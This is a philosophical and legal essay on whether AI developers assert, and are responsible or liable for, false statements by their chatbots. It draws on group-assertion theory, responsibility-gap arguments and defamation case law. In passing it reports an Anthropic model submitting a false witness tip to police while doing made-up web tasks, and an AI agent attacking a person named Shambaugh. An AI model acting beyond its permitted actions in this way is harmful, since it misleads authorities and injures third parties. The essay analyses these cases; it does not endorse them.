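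Pettit contrasts a political party with the public. An opinion poll may show that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more of every other kind of spending. Nobody can fairly accuse the public of inconsistency because, unlike a party, it has never undertaken to hold consistent views. A chatbot's replies, taken together, look more like the poll. To turn them into a company's position, someone would have to compare them with the company's other statements and correct whichever was wrong.

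### Decisions that follow the organisation chart

The philosopher Peter French, an influential defender of corporate responsibility, looked for a company's intentions in its procedures. His *corporate internal decision structure* consists of a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, usually in company policy, for recognising which decisions are the company's. Suppose one director votes for a merger to please the chairman and another because he hopes for a bonus. If the board followed its procedures and the merger fits company policy, the company has merged for its own reasons, such as expanding abroad, even if no director cared about them.

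On this account, a company clearly releases a model intentionally. Engineers train it, reviewers test it and an executive with the authority to release it signs the approval. But the sentence about Marsh comes later, and none of these people writes or approves it. Training, review and release are a procedure for deciding whether to offer a system. They would also determine what the company thinks of Marsh only if it had a rule that made the system's answers the company's own.

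An airline might have such a rule in practice. If its staff pay whatever refunds the chatbot offers, the chatbot has much the same place on the chart as a claims department. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* partly supports including machines in this way. It argues that a group can know something that none of its members knows if its structure works properly for the purposes on which the group acts. On this account, the structure may include devices that store or process information. For example, an airline can know that a passenger has booked seat 14C when only its computer has the record, and it acts on the record by refusing to sell the seat again.

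A developer doesn't usually act on what its general-purpose assistant says about local councillors. If the company's staff would never consult the assistant before deciding whether to deal with Marsh, the assistant's accusation doesn't affect what the company does. The accusation is then hard to see as the company's opinion, though the company may still have let people think the assistant was reliable.

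French's account also depends on how closely the chart matches the way a company makes decisions. In many companies, an executive settles the matter informally and the committee approves it afterwards. If only the official process counts, a company could avoid having intentions by keeping poor records. If the informal process counts too, somebody has to find out what it was, and an outsider like Marsh seldom can.

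### Spokespeople who get it wrong

Jennifer Lackey's account comes closer to the problem because it is about what companies say. She distinguishes two kinds of group assertion. In the *coordinated* kind, members act together to convey a message, as when tourists stranded on an island arrange rocks to spell "We Need Help". In the much more common *authority-based* kind, someone speaks for the group. This spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey the information, have authority to speak for the group on that subject, and be speaking by virtue of that authority.

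A chatbot's reply isn't a coordinated assertion, because the graders who helped train the model didn't know what reply their work would contribute to. They are like tourists who each put down a rock without knowing that the rocks would form a message.

The second kind is more promising, because Lackey gives spokespeople a good deal of independence. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells a spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of the disease, but the spokesperson replies that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this.

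She also argues that the spokesperson has asserted nothing. We normally criticise people for asserting things they have no reason to believe, but a spokesperson may do the job perfectly while disbelieving every word. Anyone who disputes the claim should challenge the company. Townsend accepts this part of her argument. If it is right, it weakens Butlin and Viebahn's objection that a press officer who improvises makes assertions of her own. A chatbot might then convey a company's assertions without being able to make any itself.

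The chatbot still has to satisfy the condition about intention. Lackey uses that condition partly to exclude absurd cases, such as a company trying to tell the public its name by winking. Nobody could reasonably intend to convey a name that way without a prior agreement about what winks mean. But a chatbot writes in English, which its readers understand without a special agreement. Someone who accepts that its words have their ordinary meaning could drop the condition about intention and keep the ones about authority.

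Lackey distinguishes *bad* spokespeople from *rogue* ones. A bad spokesperson has the authority to speak but, through incompetence or carelessness, says something the company didn't want said. The company has still made the assertion and must retract it. A rogue spokesperson speaks outside the permitted subjects, or is really speaking for herself, and the company can disown what she says. If Philip Morris's spokesperson didn't listen at board meetings and so admits that smoking causes emphysema, the company has made that admission, whereas a spokesperson who says the same words as a whistleblower is making the admission herself.

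By this standard, an airline's chatbot that misstates the refund policy is a bad spokesperson, and one that accuses Marsh is a rogue. But the whistleblower is a rogue because of what she is trying to do. A chatbot that contradicts the refund policy may not be trying to speak for anyone, and the airline shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by suggesting that it was. In practice, the distinction has to depend entirely on which subjects the speaker is permitted to discuss, and that test works badly for a general-purpose assistant, which may discuss almost anything.

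Lackey is strict with groups that try to disown their spokespeople. She rejects a rival theory on which a spokesperson's words are the group's only if the group doesn't object to them, because it would let Philip Morris deny years later that it had ever said smoking was safe. She also rejects Ludwig's condition that the audience must recognise the spokesperson. If a police chief properly appoints a woman to speak for the department and a sexist town refuses to accept her in the role, Lackey thinks the department still speaks through her. On this view, the trouble with the Philadelphia tip is that nobody at Anthropic had given the model authority to report anything to the police, not that the police failed to connect the tip with Anthropic.

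In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) objects that Lackey's account can't be used to distinguish assertions from other speech acts, or explicit statements from hints. These distinctions matter for chatbots, which also make promises and may seem to insinuate things. Marsili proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. On this view, the chatbot's remark about builders' permits and Marsh's second house would not be the company's assertion that she is corrupt, even if the chatbot were the company's spokesperson.

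### What a published specification adopts

Some developers publish a *model specification*, which describes how their model should behave and what it should value. It resembles the company policy in French's theory, so it might seem that an output is the company's if and only if it conforms to the specification.

The test makes it too easy for a company to disown mistakes. If the specification forbids false accusations, every false accusation violates it, so the company would own its assistant's good behaviour and none of the bad. A construction firm with a written ban on bribery could use the same reasoning to disown its salespeople's bribes. Lackey's distinction between a spokesperson's instructions and her authority helps explain the error. Her authority determines whether her words count as the company's, and she can disobey her instructions without losing it.

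An output that conforms to a company's specification isn't always the company's statement either. Suppose the specification requires the assistant to answer questions about public figures accurately, and the assistant correctly says that Marsh chairs the planning committee. The company wanted an accurate answer, but it needn't have any view on who chairs the committee. If the specification instead required the assistant to say that a certain vaccine is safe, the company would have chosen that message. A specification can therefore make a message the company's by including it, but where it only describes a way of answering, it is evidence of the tendencies the company wanted.

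### Approving a system without approving its sentences

A developer can object that it adopted a system but none of the sentences the system produces. It may also say that it couldn't have adopted them all, because it knew some would be false and some would contradict others.

Knowing that there will be mistakes isn't enough to support this objection. Authors often admit in a preface that their book must contain errors, but they have still asserted every sentence in it. The developer has a stronger case than they do because authors have read their sentences and decided to include them, while the developer has only decided to let sentences of certain kinds appear.

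Comparisons with other hosts help the developer less. A town that sets aside part of a park for public speeches doesn't adopt the speeches, and it can refer anyone who objects to the speaker, who can defend the speech or take it back. When a chatbot accuses Marsh, there may be no such person, so the developer may be unable to refer Marsh to anyone else. The lack of another speaker doesn't make the accusation the developer's, since an accusation may have no speaker at all.

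### Silence after a complaint

On Monday, Marsh sends the developer the chatbot's reply and proof that it is false. By Friday, nobody has answered, and the chatbot is still telling people that she took bribes. The developer can no longer say that it didn't know about the accusation.

Silence can amount to endorsement. Suppose a prankster writes on a café's menu board that the bakery next door has rats. The owner reads it, adds the soup of the day underneath and puts the board back outside. Customers could reasonably conclude that the owner was willing to have the café say it. Pettit describes a similar kind of endorsement within groups. Members can't vote on every procedure, but they can endorse one by not using their power to challenge it, as long as everyone knows they have that power.

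Lackey gives silence a different role. In one example, people protest outside a dean's office, and one of them, Mary, tells reporters what "we" object to. On the first day she is only giving her own view of what the group thinks. If she keeps doing this and nobody in the group objects, their silence eventually gives her the authority to speak for them, but it doesn't turn her statement on the first day into the group's.

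The same limit seems right for Marsh. If the developer's silence made Monday's accusation its own from the start, then what happened on Friday would determine who had made the accusation on Monday. Lackey's objection to letting groups undo their assertions later applies here in reverse. It is better to treat adopting the accusation as a new act. The accusation didn't come from the developer on Monday, but after a long silence a reader may have grounds to say that the developer now stands behind it.

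Silence counts in this way only if the complaint reaches someone who could act on it, that person has enough time to look into it, and people have reason to expect an answer if the company disagrees. A large developer may receive thousands of complaints, some from people who did take bribes, so a few days' silence may show only that nobody has opened the letter. The operator of MJ Rathbun had less excuse for silence because they knew about the attack on Shambaugh.

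The chatbot will probably not repeat the exact sentence that Marsh sent in. Next time it may say that she "accepted payments from builders", so if the developer has adopted anything, it is the accusation, however it is worded. The developer can disown the accusation even if it can't find it among the model's parameters and remove it. It can write to Marsh and publish a correction, which would make it much harder to argue that the developer had adopted the accusation, even if the chatbot made it again. Marsh might then have a different complaint, that the developer knew its product was still repeating a falsehood.

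### The company and the model as two agents

List suggests that there may be another agent besides the company and its staff. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Companies meet this definition, and he thinks some AI systems do too. He describes companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If he is right, a company that deploys an autonomous system may have created a second agent, whose statements are not necessarily the company's.

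List also notes that a company's attitudes depend wholly on its members' attitudes and how the company organises them, so the members constitute the company, whereas designers only influence an AI system. List compares this to the way parents influence a child who grows up. The difference makes it harder to extend the discursive dilemma to chatbots. The workers' company got its position on the pay rise from their votes, even though none of them agreed with the result. The accusation against Marsh didn't come from anyone's judgement about her in that way.

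But being an agent isn't enough to make something responsible. List also requires the ability to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, access to the relevant information, and control over one's choices. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these requirements or its legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring responsibility to a group plausibly works only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. Under an agreement that the developer will answer for its chatbot, Marsh would know where to send her complaint, but the agreement wouldn't show that the developer had accused her.

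### Only people

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the company's own voice. Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit quotes, called talk of a group's beliefs and decisions "plainly metaphorical". On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. By that standard, a developer believes that Marsh took bribes only if most of its staff do.

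The workers' pay rise is a problem for Quinton's view, since the company decides to give it up when no worker wants to. He could reply that "the company decided" only means that the workers agreed to a procedure and followed it. That reply brings him close to his opponents on chatbots. Whether a company has a mind or is only a set of people with agreed procedures, its chatbot's words are the company's only if somebody there has accepted an arrangement that makes them so. An airline may have done this for refunds, but a developer that only offers an assistant to the public hasn't obviously done it for accusations against councillors.

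Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, regards it as especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another's conduct, and writes that responsibility "belongs essentially to the individual". This claim doesn't depend on whether companies can speak. If he is right, Marsh's complaint against the developer has to become a complaint against particular people. It may be possible to find the employee who read her letter and ignored it, but the accusation itself came from a model that hundreds of people helped to build, perhaps none of whom had heard of her.

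## Who can be blamed when no one intended the utterance

If Lewis was right that only individuals can be responsible, Helen Marsh has to find a person to blame for the chatbot's claim that she took bribes. Helping to cause the claim isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, since the electricians who wired the data centre did that too. On the usual view, people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing.

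### Control and knowledge

A resident who tells a reporter that Marsh took bribes meets both conditions. She could have kept quiet, and she knows whom she is accusing and of what. The developer's staff could have trained the model differently, added a filter or postponed the release, so they had some control over how often the chatbot made false accusations. But none of them could have stopped this particular accusation, because nobody saw it before the user did. They probably knew that chatbots sometimes make things up about people, but they may never have heard of Marsh.

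Whether the staff meet the conditions therefore depends on how we describe what happened. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recommends describing outcomes precisely when looking for someone to blame in a large organisation. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but someone may have caused the failure to take the usual safety precautions. With a chatbot, precision can also help the developer avoid blame, because the more exactly we describe the sentence about Marsh, the fewer people had any control over it. Marsh will do better to ask which precautions somebody skipped.

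There is even less reason to blame a user who only asked whether Marsh was honest. That user controlled the question but had no idea what the answer would be. If the user then repeats the accusation to the neighbours without checking it, that is a separate act, which the user controls and understands.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The division works because the manufacturer specifies what the product will do and the operator takes control on those terms. A machine that learns disrupts this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. Nobody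 programmed the lift to do that, and its manufacturer couldn't have predicted it.

His argument, with one unstated step added, is this:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has picked up from examples and from its surroundings, which no programmer wrote down or can check line by line.
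3. So its makers and operators can't predict or control some of what it does.
4. So it is unjust to hold them responsible for the harm that this behaviour causes.
5. The machine can't be morally responsible either (the unstated step).
6. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias doesn't think people will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen until people find some way to deal with it in morality and law.

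The argument fits chatbots less well than his own examples. His hardest cases are machines that keep learning while people use them, such as a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. A chatbot's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can test the same model the public will use. Testing can't cover every question, but it can show roughly how often false accusations appear.

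In a footnote, Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge as no use in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't go wrong. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street can't predict which passer-by they will hit, and nobody would accept this as an excuse. But knowing the rate doesn't establish blame either. A surgeon may know that one patient in a thousand dies during a certain operation and still be right to perform it. Someone who knows the rate runs the risk knowingly, but we still have to ask whether they should run it.

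In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer didn't control the aircraft's decision. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

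He concedes that the officer would remain responsible if the weapon's autonomy amounted only to unpredictability, as with long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. The accusation against Marsh looks much more like a stray shell than like the decision of a grown-up child. The developer would benefit more from the comparison with children, so it has a motive to exaggerate its chatbot's independence. The programmers' warning doesn't transfer well to Marsh's case either. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may shift some responsibility to users who rely on it, but Marsh isn't a user and accepted no such risk.

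### Many hands

Marsh's difficulty may come from the number of people involved and have nothing to do with machine learning. Suppose a data engineer left a gossip site in the training text, a grader preferred confident replies, a tester checked for false claims about celebrities but not about local officials, and a manager allowed only two weeks for testing. If any of them had acted differently, the chatbot wouldn't have accused Marsh. But each made only a small mistake, so it would be harsh to blame the grader for her losing an election.

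Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 paper about governments. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He doesn't think this excuses everyone. An official might say "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", but the others could say the same, and if the excuse worked for all of them, nobody would be responsible. In his later work, though, Thompson accepts that even after we give each person their share of blame, the harm may be far out of proportion to what any of them did.

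Many hands and a responsibility gap can look the same to Marsh, but we can tell them apart by imagining that one engineer did all the work. If she left in the gossip site, rewarded overconfidence, skipped the tests on local officials and rushed the release, she was careless four times and Marsh can reasonably blame her. In that case, the trouble with the team was that its members had divided the carelessness among them. If the lone engineer was careful throughout and still doesn't deserve blame, dividing the work can't explain why Marsh has no one to blame. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) also uses a lone engineer to keep the two problems separate.

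In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, argues that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome. The developer could present Marsh with all four in a single reply. It might tell her that several teams had worked on the model, that all chatbots hallucinate, that the AI had made an error, and that the company's terms of use disclaim responsibility for what the chatbot writes. All of this could be true, and she still would not know whether anybody had been careless.

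### Choices made before the conversation

A driver too drunk to steer has little control when he crashes. We still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for the idea that a person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of the harm may still be to blame because of an earlier choice. Applied to Marsh, tracing shifts the focus from the conversation to the decisions to train, test and release the chatbot.

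Tracing requires that the person could have foreseen something about the outcome when making the earlier choice, and it matters how specific that must be. For Thompson, it is enough that an executive should have known that a drilling crew was likely to make mistakes such as skipping a procedure, for example because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. The executive needn't have foreseen which crew would skip which procedure. By that standard, the developer's staff needed only a reason to expect false accusations against people like Marsh, even if they had never heard of her.

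Whether a developer deserves blame depends on how it dealt with the risk. *Negligence* is failing to take reasonable care, including failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. *Recklessness* is knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification. Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong. She can't predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. A developer would likewise be to blame if it had never tested what its chatbot wrote about private individuals or local politicians.

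It can be hard to show that recklessness harmed a particular person. Suppose tests show that the chatbot makes one false accusation in every 10,000 answers about local officials. A filter would catch nine out of ten of these, but a manager leaves it out because it makes replies a second slower. After a million such answers, the chatbot has made about 100 false accusations, about 90 of which the filter would have caught. If the filter was equally likely to catch any of them, there is a 90% chance that it would have caught the one about Marsh. The manager was reckless either way, but nobody may ever know whether leaving out the filter harmed Marsh.

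In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's staff let the model carry out made-up tasks on live web pages without forbidding it to submit forms. Many web pages contain forms, and a made-up task is likely to produce made-up entries, so some false submission seems foreseeable, even if a false witness tip in a murder case doesn't. That is a reason to suspect negligence, though it isn't clear what the staff had considered. The delay in telling the police is easier to judge. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after the model sent it and took at least another nine days to report it. Someone could be to blame for that delay even if the tip itself was nobody's fault.

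Some philosophers doubt that negligence deserves blame at all, because a negligent person fails to think of something rather than choosing to do wrong. Königs replies that, if they are right, careless people are blameless whatever machines they use. That would be a problem about negligence in general, not specific to AI.

### Whether a gap remains

Now suppose the manager installs the filter, the testers do their work thoroughly, and the company warns users and answers complaints. The chatbot still makes about 10 false accusations in a million answers, and one of them is about Marsh. This case should involve a responsibility gap if any case does.

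Königs doesn't rule out such gaps, but he presents people who believe in them with a dilemma. They could say that a machine's autonomy excuses everyone, including the careless and the malicious, which is very hard to believe. Otherwise they have to find conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. The careful developer isn't an example, because a careful manufacturer of ordinary brakes isn't to blame either when one set in a million fails. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for this, and society bears the cost.

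Marsh's case feels different because false accusations used to come from people. If a fluent paragraph said that a councillor took bribes, somebody had nearly always written it, and that person was usually lying, careless or misinformed. Johannes Himmelreich uses this comparison in his definition of a gap, which exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that this depends on which human we imagine. A malicious reporter would be to blame for accusing Marsh, but a reporter fooled by a convincing forgery might not be.

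Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to some human. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then we were mistaken to demand that someone be responsible, and there is still no gap.

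This is a reasonable thing to say about punishment. If nobody did anything wrong, Marsh has no right to see somebody suffer for it. But she may want other things. A European Commission report, which Danaher also describes, divides the supposed gap into several: there may be nobody to blame, nobody to explain in public what happened, nobody to pay compensation, or nobody with a duty to prevent the next case. The careful developer leaves only the first gap open. It can explain the accusation and work to prevent others, and Königs points out that it might be fair to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes to replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Some such division seems necessary, because even when nobody is to blame,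 somebody may still be responsible for nearly everything else Marsh is asking for.

### Commanders and volunteers

Armies have long had to deal with harm their commanders didn't intend. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their soldiers' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons.

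A company could copy command responsibility by putting one executive in charge of what its chatbot writes about real people. If she learns that it is accusing councillors of bribery and does nothing, she is to blame for her own inaction. If she has done everything she reasonably could, she is as blameless as a careful commander, because command responsibility isn't supposed to make a commander guilty of whatever happens. The company might also choose someone too junior. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position *moral crumple zones*, because they absorb the blame for a system they had little power over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

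Thompson recommends something similar for organisations in general. They should appoint overseers to find and correct flaws in how the organisation works, not only search the past for culprits. If the overseers neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame next time. He wants them to be independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. An overseer of chatbots would face the same conflict, because the company that sells a model usually holds the best evidence of what the model tends to write.

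Someone might instead volunteer to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* is about whether people can take responsibility for harm that an AI system has caused just by performing a speech act. The answer probably depends on the kind of responsibility. If a chief executive who joined the company yesterday announces that she takes full responsibility for the accusation, she can acquire a duty to correct it and compensate Marsh, much as a person can take on a friend's debt, but she can't become guilty of what happened before she arrived. Thompson complains that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, and Marsh gains nothing if a volunteer accepts the blame but none of the duties.

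### Answerable for a blameless sentence

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and David Shoemaker's work separates out a third. *Attributability* concerns whether conduct expresses someone's character or values. *Answerability* concerns whether others can properly ask someone for reasons. *Accountability* concerns the demands that people make of one another. As Cooper and colleagues quote Watson, we "respond adversely" when others fail to meet them, which includes blaming them. (In discussions of companies and governments, "accountability" often has a wider sense that includes explaining oneself to the public.)

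| | Careful developer | Developer whose manager left out the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The accusation reveals nothing about anyone's character | The choice may reveal that the manager cared more about speed than about people like Marsh |
| Answerability | Marsh can ask what happened and why the company thought its precautions were enough | She can also ask why there was no filter |
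| Accountability | She has no good reason to blame anyone | She can blame the manager |

The careful developer's place in the middle row is the controversial one. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends it with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't have stopped in time. He holds that people are morally answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

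Kiener's argument relies on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promise to take your children to the beach and can't, your reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit someone, explaining himself to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes and admits that the argument isn't conclusive. A sceptic could say that the driver owes the parents kindness, as a bystander would, and that calling this responsibility adds nothing. But the parents can demand an explanation from the driver in a way they can't from a bystander, and the sceptic has to account for that.

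Shoemaker would disagree with Kiener about the driver, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. As Kiener reports his view, people are answerable if they have grounds to look back at how they made a decision and change it. The driver has no such grounds, but a developer often will, since a false accusation that got past the filter may show how to improve it. So even on Shoemaker's stricter view, a developer would often be answerable for an accusation that reveals nothing about the character of anyone who works for it.

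Kiener's account makes many people answerable. He holds that even a small contribution is enough and that adding contributors doesn't make anyone less answerable, though some may have a stronger obligation to answer than others. He therefore describes this as an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. For Marsh, this could be as bad as having nobody, because the data engineer, the grader, the tester and the manager may each wait for the others to write to her. It is probably better for the company to answer for them all. It can do this whether or not it has a mind, as long as somebody there has the job of finding out what happened.

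### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having, though nearly everyone else in this debate assumes they are bad. His reason is what he calls tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does. She may feel guilty for years, and a grieving family may blame her for a decision that nobody could have made well. If a reliable system chooses instead, writing that patient B should have the ventilator, no one has to carry that burden, as long as people don't look for someone to blame.

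One objection is that the hospital chose to use the system and so is still responsible for what it recommends. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be entirely justified even when the choice being delegated has no right answer, much as two sides in a dispute can be right to accept an arbitrator. Another objection is that companies will use delegation as cover for choices that weren't tragic. Danaher takes this risk seriously and wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests insurance funds that would compensate victims without making any individual liable.

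His argument doesn't apply to the accusation against Marsh, and he doesn't mean it to cover such cases. No obligation to anyone else required the chatbot to say something false about her. Choosing the filter's setting is closer to what he has in mind. A stricter filter would block more false accusations but also more true reports of corruption, which voters have good reason to want. Either kind of mistake will hurt someone. That is a reason to be lenient with people who chose the setting carefully, but there is no gap in responsibility, because they made the choice themselves and can explain it.

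### Whom users blame

Users don't agree on whom to blame for what a chatbot writes. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one that, for instance, flattered the user or asked for private information. Some participants held companies and developers responsible for the manipulative replies, some the model itself, and some users. They often described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

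This small study of how people think can't show how common each view is. The participants were also judging replies that might have manipulated them, and people may assign blame differently when a chatbot harms someone outside the conversation. Still, the study suggests that Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer was plausible. A participant who blames the model might be describing what went wrong or saying the model deserves the blame, and a company would benefit if people confused the two.

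People who use AI to write may fare worst. In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that they deserve less credit than usual for good text, because it took less of their own skill and effort, but can deserve full blame for bad text if they used the AI carelessly. This seems fair when someone reads a draft and publishes it under their own name. It hardly applies to a user who asks about Marsh and reads the answer without publishing it.

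### Taking it back

Normally, only the person who made a claim can retract it. If nobody asserted that Marsh took bribes, strictly speaking nobody can retract the claim. The developer can still correct it by writing that its chatbot has falsely told people that Marsh took bribes. A correction is a new assertion, and the developer would clearly be the one making it. The correction would also help Marsh more than a retraction, because people sometimes retract claims they still believe but can't prove.

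If a user objects, the chatbot may itself retract the accusation against Marsh and apologize. That helps the user but doesn't correct the accusation in other conversations. It also doesn't show that the accusation was false, since a chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects would retract a true statement just as readily.

What the developer can sincerely apologise for depends on what its staff did. The manager who left out the filter can apologise for that decision. A careful developer has no such fault to confess and would mislead Marsh by inventing one. But it should say more than that it is sorry this happened to her, because a stranger could say the same. Kiener expects the lorry driver to acknowledge his part in the accident, explain how he took care and assure the parents that he respects other people's moral rights. The developer can likewise tell Marsh that the accusation came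 from its chatbot, how it got past the filter and what the company has changed. It shouldn't promise that the chatbot will never accuse her again unless it can make sure of that.

A newspaper can print a correction where the readers of the original article are likely to see it. The accusation against Marsh appeared in separate private conversations, and few of the people who read it will see a notice on the developer's website. If the developer keeps records of conversations, it could search them for her name and write to the users who received the accusation. If it has deleted the records, perhaps to protect those users' privacy, it can't know whom to tell.

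## Who counts as the publisher in defamation law

Helen Marsh may also want to sue. To claim defamation, she would first have to identify who *published* the false statement, meaning who communicated it to someone other than her. She could do this without settling who asserted it. The statement that she took bribes reached a third person as soon as a user read it. If Marsh had been the only one to ask the chatbot about herself, the statement would not have been published under the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries. Even if the Philadelphia tip had named a suspect, it wouldn't have counted as published while it sat unread among the spam.

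### Newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies

Under the common law, people who help to spread a statement have different responsibilities depending on their role:

| Role | Example | Responsibility for a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A newspaper that prints it | Much the same as the writer's |
| Distributor | A shop that sells the newspaper | Only if the shop knew or should have known about it |
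| Conduit | A telephone company whose line carries it | Usually none |

These are the American labels. English judges traditionally got to a similar result by giving the shop a defence of innocent dissemination.

Defamation law treats a newspaper as the publisher of what it prints, because its staff choose the content and can check it first. This includes readers' letters, since the newspaper needn't have written an accusation or agreed with it to count as its publisher. A shopkeeper who sells newspapers is in a different position because he can't read every one before opening the shop. So is a telephone company, which has no business listening to its customers' calls.

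An AI company doesn't fit any of these roles well. Its staff may know no more about a particular reply than a telephone company knows about a particular call. But a caller supplies the words on a telephone line, and the shopkeeper's excuse assumes that somebody else wrote the newspaper, whereas nobody outside the AI company supplied the claim that Marsh took bribes.

### A verse on the golf club wall

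People can publish words they didn't write by leaving them where others will read them. The leading English case is *Byrne v Deane* (1937). Someone had told the police about illegal gambling machines at a golf club, and a typed verse then appeared on the club's wall. Its writer hoped the informer would "byrnn in hell". Byrne, a member, sued the club's proprietors. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the verse up could amount to publishing it. Lord Justice Greene asked whether the proprietors, by not removing the verse, had really made themselves responsible for it staying there. He thought the answer might be different if someone had carved the words deep into the stonework, where removing them would take great trouble and expense. Byrne still lost, because most of the judges believed decent people wouldn't think less of someone for reporting a crime.

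Marsh could use this case once she has complained to the developer. The comparison isn't exact, because taking down one verse ends the matter, while a chatbot can write a new version of the accusation for the next user. Greene's point about the stonework could help a developer that can't remove the model's tendency to repeat the accusation, but it would help less if filtering Marsh's name would stop it.

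Judges have been more lenient with search engines. In 2009 the English judge Mr Justice Eady decided that Google hadn't published a search snippet that connected a training company with a scam. The user had chosen the search terms, a program had found the words on someone else's page, and nobody at Google had been involved. In *Google v Defteros* (2022), Australia's highest court held by five judges to two that Google hadn't published a newspaper article about a lawyer just by linking to it. Both cases involved a page that someone else had written, but if the lack of human involvement were enough by itself, Eady's reasoning would protect chatbot companies too.

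### Germany's rulings on autocomplete and search

German courts deal with the same problem by asking who has interfered with someone's personality rights, which include a company's interest in its business reputation. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm done by another. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that ordinary search engines have counted as indirect interferers, which are liable only after someone notifies them of a manifest violation. A court can order either kind to stop without finding it at fault.

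Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on Google's autocomplete function in 2013. A businessman had found that typing his name brought up the suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud", which Google's program had generated from other people's searches. The court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions as its own content, because its program had combined the words. But the court didn't require Google to check suggestions in advance, only to act after learning of a possible violation.

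In 2018 the same court refused to make Google check web pages before listing them. It reasoned that people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that Google usually has no contact with the people who write the pages and so can't easily investigate the pages' claims. Google has to act only when it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

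### An online bookshop and a scam

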